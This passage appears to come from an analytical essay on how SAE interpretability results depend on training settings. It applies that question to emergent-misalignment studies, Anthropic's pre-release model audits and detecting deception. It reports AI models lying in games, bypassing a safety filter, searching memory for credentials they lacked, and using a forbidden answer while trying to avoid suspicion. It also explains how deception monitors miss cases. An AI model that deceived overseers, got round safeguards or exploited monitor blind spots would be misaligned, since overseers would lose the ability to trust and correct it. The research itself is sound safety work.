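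Dependence on settings still matters for claims about SAEs in general. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares probes on Gemma-2-27B's ordinary activations with probes on SAE latents for detecting several kinds of lie. The latents gave no clear improvement, except for some probes in a setting where deception overlapped with safety-related signals. To save computation, the researchers extracted latents from only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and they limit their conclusion to this setup. Concluding that SAEs don't help detect lies would require testing other layers and other SAEs.

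### Hypotheses about texts

Peng and colleagues argue that a hypothesis can be tested without the latent that suggested it. Once a researcher suspects that headlines about surprise get more clicks, she can have people or a language model mark which headlines mention surprise, and compare their clicks with those of the other headlines. From then on, in their words, "the activations are no longer needed". If the latent had missed half of those headlines, the annotations would reveal it. If another SAE had split surprise into three latents, the relationship between surprise and clicks would be the same.

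A researcher looking for hypotheses can choose an SAE for its readable latents. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on randomly sampled activations with SAEs trained on activations chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied activations gave better automated interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons but generally worse reconstruction. The researcher might accept that trade-off, since she won't rely on the reconstruction afterwards.

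The argument works only if the check uses new data. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, none of which has any real relationship with clicks, and the researcher tests them all at the usual 5% level. She should expect

16,384 × 0.05 ≈ 819

false positives. The most impressive of them will look very convincing. If the tests are independent, the smallest of 16,384 *p*-values will average about 0.00006.

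Annotating the same headlines again doesn't reveal whether a correlation is due to chance. If headlines about cats happened to get more clicks in this collection, accurate annotations for cats will show the same correlation.

Trying more SAEs makes the problem worse, because ten SAEs of this size would produce about 8,190 false positives on average. That holds even if the SAEs share many latents, although many of the false positives would then be duplicates. A strict correction has to count the latents of all ten SAEs, so its threshold is ten times lower than for one. A researcher who tries ten SAEs and reports only the most successful one hides how many tests she ran.

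Testing on fresh data fixes this, however many SAEs she tried. If she picks her 20 best hypotheses and tests them on headlines she has never used, she should expect only one false positive at the 5% level. The stricter threshold that Movva and colleagues used for their 20 hypotheses keeps the chance of even one below 5%. Fresh data can't recover the hypotheses her SAE failed to suggest, so she can say that surprise matters, but not that she has found everything that matters.

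A result that passes a strict correction may also depend on other choices in the analysis. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* uses a public SAE to study a model that Anthropic deliberately trained to be deceptive. It compares responses in which the model concealed something with responses in which it confessed, and 43 latents differed significantly after a strict correction. The difference appeared again in separately released datasets when the analysis measured only the assistant's responses, but disappeared when it averaged over whole conversations, perhaps because the user's words diluted the signal. The count of 43 comes from one SAE and one way of averaging, but the broader claim that concealing and confessing look different inside the model could hold for others.

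### Accounts of how a model computes

Peng and colleagues extend their argument to claims about a model's workings, saying that it is also easy to check whether a proposed latent for addition is active while the model adds. But this check usually uses the same latent that suggested the idea, because nobody can see a concept in a list of activations. Checking whether a headline mentions surprise doesn't require an SAE, since people can read the headline and decide.

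Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied why a model that developers fine-tune on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car repairs, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o and narrowed these down in three steps:

1. They measured each latent's average activation on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 latents that had increased most.
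2. They increased each of the 1,000 in the original model and looked for malicious answers.
3. They adjusted the strength for each latent so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten latents that had the strongest effect.

The passages that activated these ten latents suggested characters with bad intentions. One latent, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", was especially effective. Decreasing the latents in the fine-tuned models made malicious answers less common, which is good evidence that the latents' directions affect the behaviour. The same latents worked across several fine-tuned models.

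However, all these steps use the same SAE. If another SAE had split the toxic persona into five latents, each might have had too little effect to reach the final ten. So the number of latents and their labels could easily change with the settings. The claim that fine-tuning strengthens something like a malicious character depends less on the settings, partly because Wang and colleagues have evidence for it that doesn't involve latents. When they rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or named a well-known jailbreak character. Models rewarded for correct advice mentioned such characters much less often.

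A year later, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) used SAEs to compare four open models before and after similar fine-tuning. The researchers again found that latents for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active. Increasing a single latent made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and steering could also bring misaligned models nearly back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these latents, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

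This evidence supports the general account, which held up when both the SAEs and the models changed. It is less informative about GPT-4o's ten latents, because if the latents in the open models had been completely different, researchers could not have told whether the SAEs or the models were responsible. To tell, they would need several SAEs trained on the same model.

### What two safety audits checked

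Anthropic has used SAEs to audit its own models before release, where a mistake about a model's workings could affect what people believe about its safety. The 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes what Anthropic believes was the first such audit of a leading model. The auditors trained one SAE on a middle layer of the model, partway through the later stages of the model's training. They confirmed that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other versions of the model. This shows that the SAE could be reused, but not that another SAE would have found the same latents.

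On tests of misbehaviour, latents for fake or fictional content were among those that had become most active by the end of training. This led to the previous section's finding that suppressing the model's recognition of tests made it misbehave more often. The auditors ran two checks that bear on instrument-dependence. They suppressed four directions derived from pairs of contrasting prompts, which do not depend on how the SAE divides up concepts. They also suppressed ten random latents with equal strength. With the random latents suppressed, the model mentioned being tested somewhat less often but took no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios, so the misbehaviour was not simply a result of disturbing the model.

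The agreement between the methods is a little weaker than it looks. The auditors chose ten latents to test. They found four by comparing model versions and the other six by less systematic means, which included searching for latents with directions similar to those from the contrasting prompts. Latents found through that search were bound to resemble the other method's directions.

The auditors also tested whether the four original latents predicted behaviour without any intervention on the model. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, the latents' activity distinguished misaligned from aligned responses better than chance, but only weakly. So evaluation awareness probably influences behaviour, but these four latents explain little of the variation.

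In its 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again trained one SAE but relied less on it alone, also using directions for emotions and personality traits and an activation verbalizer. The verbalizer is an earlier version of the model that Anthropic trained to describe activations in words. It can invent details and could share blind spots with the model under investigation, but it isn't limited to describing activations with a few latents from a fixed list.

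In one case the second method changed the interpretation. A safety filter had stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission into a script, and the model planned to let the user add it later instead. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, so someone who had only their labels might reasonably have concluded that the model knew it was doing something wrong. But the verbalizer's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the latents as tracking that the model was bypassing a check, but not whether the model thought this was wrong.

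Another case shows why an intervention can be hard to interpret. The model was searching a computer's memory for credentials it lacked while a latent for unsafe and risky code was active. Suppressing the latent reduced the searching, as one might expect if the latent drove it. But increasing the latent also reduced the searching, because the model more often stopped and refused. An auditor who tried only one direction would have missed half of the explanation, whichever SAE she used.

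These audits varied the prompts, interventions and methods more than the SAE. That was probably sensible for their main conclusions, because a second SAE would have been a less independent check. But the audits don't show how many of the latents in their charts would reappear in another SAE training run.

### Claims that a concept is absent

Both audits also drew conclusions from the absence of certain latents. In the 2025 audit, Anthropic reported that its analysis of changes during training had found no latents related to deception or secrecy, but that the experiments were "far from airtight" and could not rule deception out. One reason for this caution is that the analysis ranked latents by how much they had changed, so a deception latent that was equally active early and late in training would not have ranked near the top.

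A silent latent is good evidence of absence only if it rarely misses the concept. By Bayes' rule,

P(present | silent) = P(present) × miss rate / [P(present) × miss rate + P(absent) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceiving her on some task, and the deception latent gives false alarms 1% of the time. If the latent catches 95% of cases, its silence lowers the probability to

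0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. If it catches only 60%, the probability is still about 4.3%, roughly eight times as high. If it catches 20%, the probability is about 8.2%, and the auditor has learned almost nothing.

The settings matter here because they affect how many cases a latent misses. Absorption, for example, adds exceptions that can't be seen from the label, and some settings produce more of it than others. Two auditors could study the same model, each find a latent labelled "deception", and each see that it doesn't activate. One might be justified in using the 0.6% figure and the other only the 4.3% figure, but they couldn't tell which from the labels.

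The false-alarm rate is easier to control. In the 2026 audit, Anthropic flagged a transcript if a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a comparison set. If ordinary transcripts resemble that set, each latent flags about 1% of them, as in the example. People then reviewed the most worrying groups of flagged transcripts and could discard false alarms. This review couldn't reveal transcripts that the latents had missed, and this kind of threshold doesn't determine how many there are.

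One conclusion from that audit depends on this missing figure. The model had been told not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer, and used it while trying not to look suspicious. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took to suggest that the search was an accident. Latents for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared, which supports the argument by showing that they could respond in this transcript. But responding to an answer that is already visible may be easier than responding to an intention to find it, and Anthropic's inference requires the latents to detect the intention.

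*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry about misses. The researchers gave each model the transcript of a party game in which the model secretly led one side and would probably lose if it admitted this. All 38 models tested lied at least once. In Gemma, latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most examples of lying. Only a latent for secrecy was reliably active. The researchers also adjusted more than 100 deception-related latents in a Llama model. None of the changes stopped the lies, although adjusting latents for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

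The researchers call these results preliminary, and two to 30 trials per model are too few to estimate a miss rate. The results also don't show that the SAEs lacked a suitable latent. The labels may be at fault, because a latent whose top passages *describe* deception may not be active when the model deceives. Or the model may represent a lie in a game as ordinary play. The researchers used SAEs from several sources, but on different models, so the results don't show whether another SAE on the same model would have done better. Under any of these explanations, an auditor should take very little reassurance from an inactive latent labelled "deception" until somebody has tested it on lies.

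More SAEs can help if they miss different cases. If two latents each catch 60% of cases and have a 1% false alarm rate, and their errors are independent, the probability of a case drops from 10% to about 1.8% when neither fires. If they always make the same errors, it drops only to 4.3%, the same as with one latent. It would be risky to assume the lower figure for SAEs that differ only in their seed.

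A linear probe or a verbalizer might be a better second check, but methods can disagree about what they detect. In the 2026 audit, a probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, and Anthropic had more confidence in the transcripts that both had flagged. It makes sense to be more confident that a concept is present when both methods flag it, but a flag from either one is a reason to doubt that the concept is absent.

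The best remedy is to measure the miss rate on cases where the concept is known to be present. For deception, these cases can come from models that researchers have trained to deceive, provided the cases resemble the deception that people fear. An auditor could also train a linear probe on them and use whichever of the probe and the SAE misses fewer. If nobody has anticipated a concept, there are no examples on which to measure a miss rate. An SAE may still reveal an unexpected problem, but if it reveals none, that is only weak evidence that none exist.

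### The pragmatist's answer

A pragmatist can accept all of this and still judge SAEs by their usefulness. An auditor who relies on an SAE may wrongly clear a deceptive model because a latent did not activate. A researcher whose account of a computation does not hold for a different SAE will make bad predictions about her next experiment. Both errors make the SAE less useful, so the pragmatist already has a reason to care about them.

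That answer seems right, but accepting it means giving up the claim that instrument-dependence is unimportant. An auditor who wants to use a latent to show that a concept is absent has to know how often the latent fails to activate when the concept is present. That depends on how well the latent matches the concept, which is what the realist wanted to know, and a good score on another task doesn't measure it. Ghosh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their experiments on training data. They recommend matching the amount of data to the goal and, for claims about particular latents, checking that those latents can be reproduced.

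The pragmatist doesn't have to concede that there is one correct list of concepts. If two SAEs had different latents but each caught 95% of deception, an auditor could use either. The latents can change with the settings as long as her conclusion stays the same. This is compatible with Smith and colleagues' hope that a decent approximation will be enough, although how good it has to be depends on the use. A latent that catches 60% of harmful requests could be worth adding to other filters, but at that rate its failure to activate would be poor grounds for declaring a model safe.

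The answer also assumes that people will notice failures. A classifier that lets harmful requests through will usually produce complaints or bad test results, and a false hypothesis about headlines will fail on new headlines. But if a model conceals something and the latent for concealment doesn't activate, the audit may fail without any sign. A pragmatist who waited for bad consequences would learn of the mistake too late, so for claims like this she has to test the latent on known cases before relying on it.
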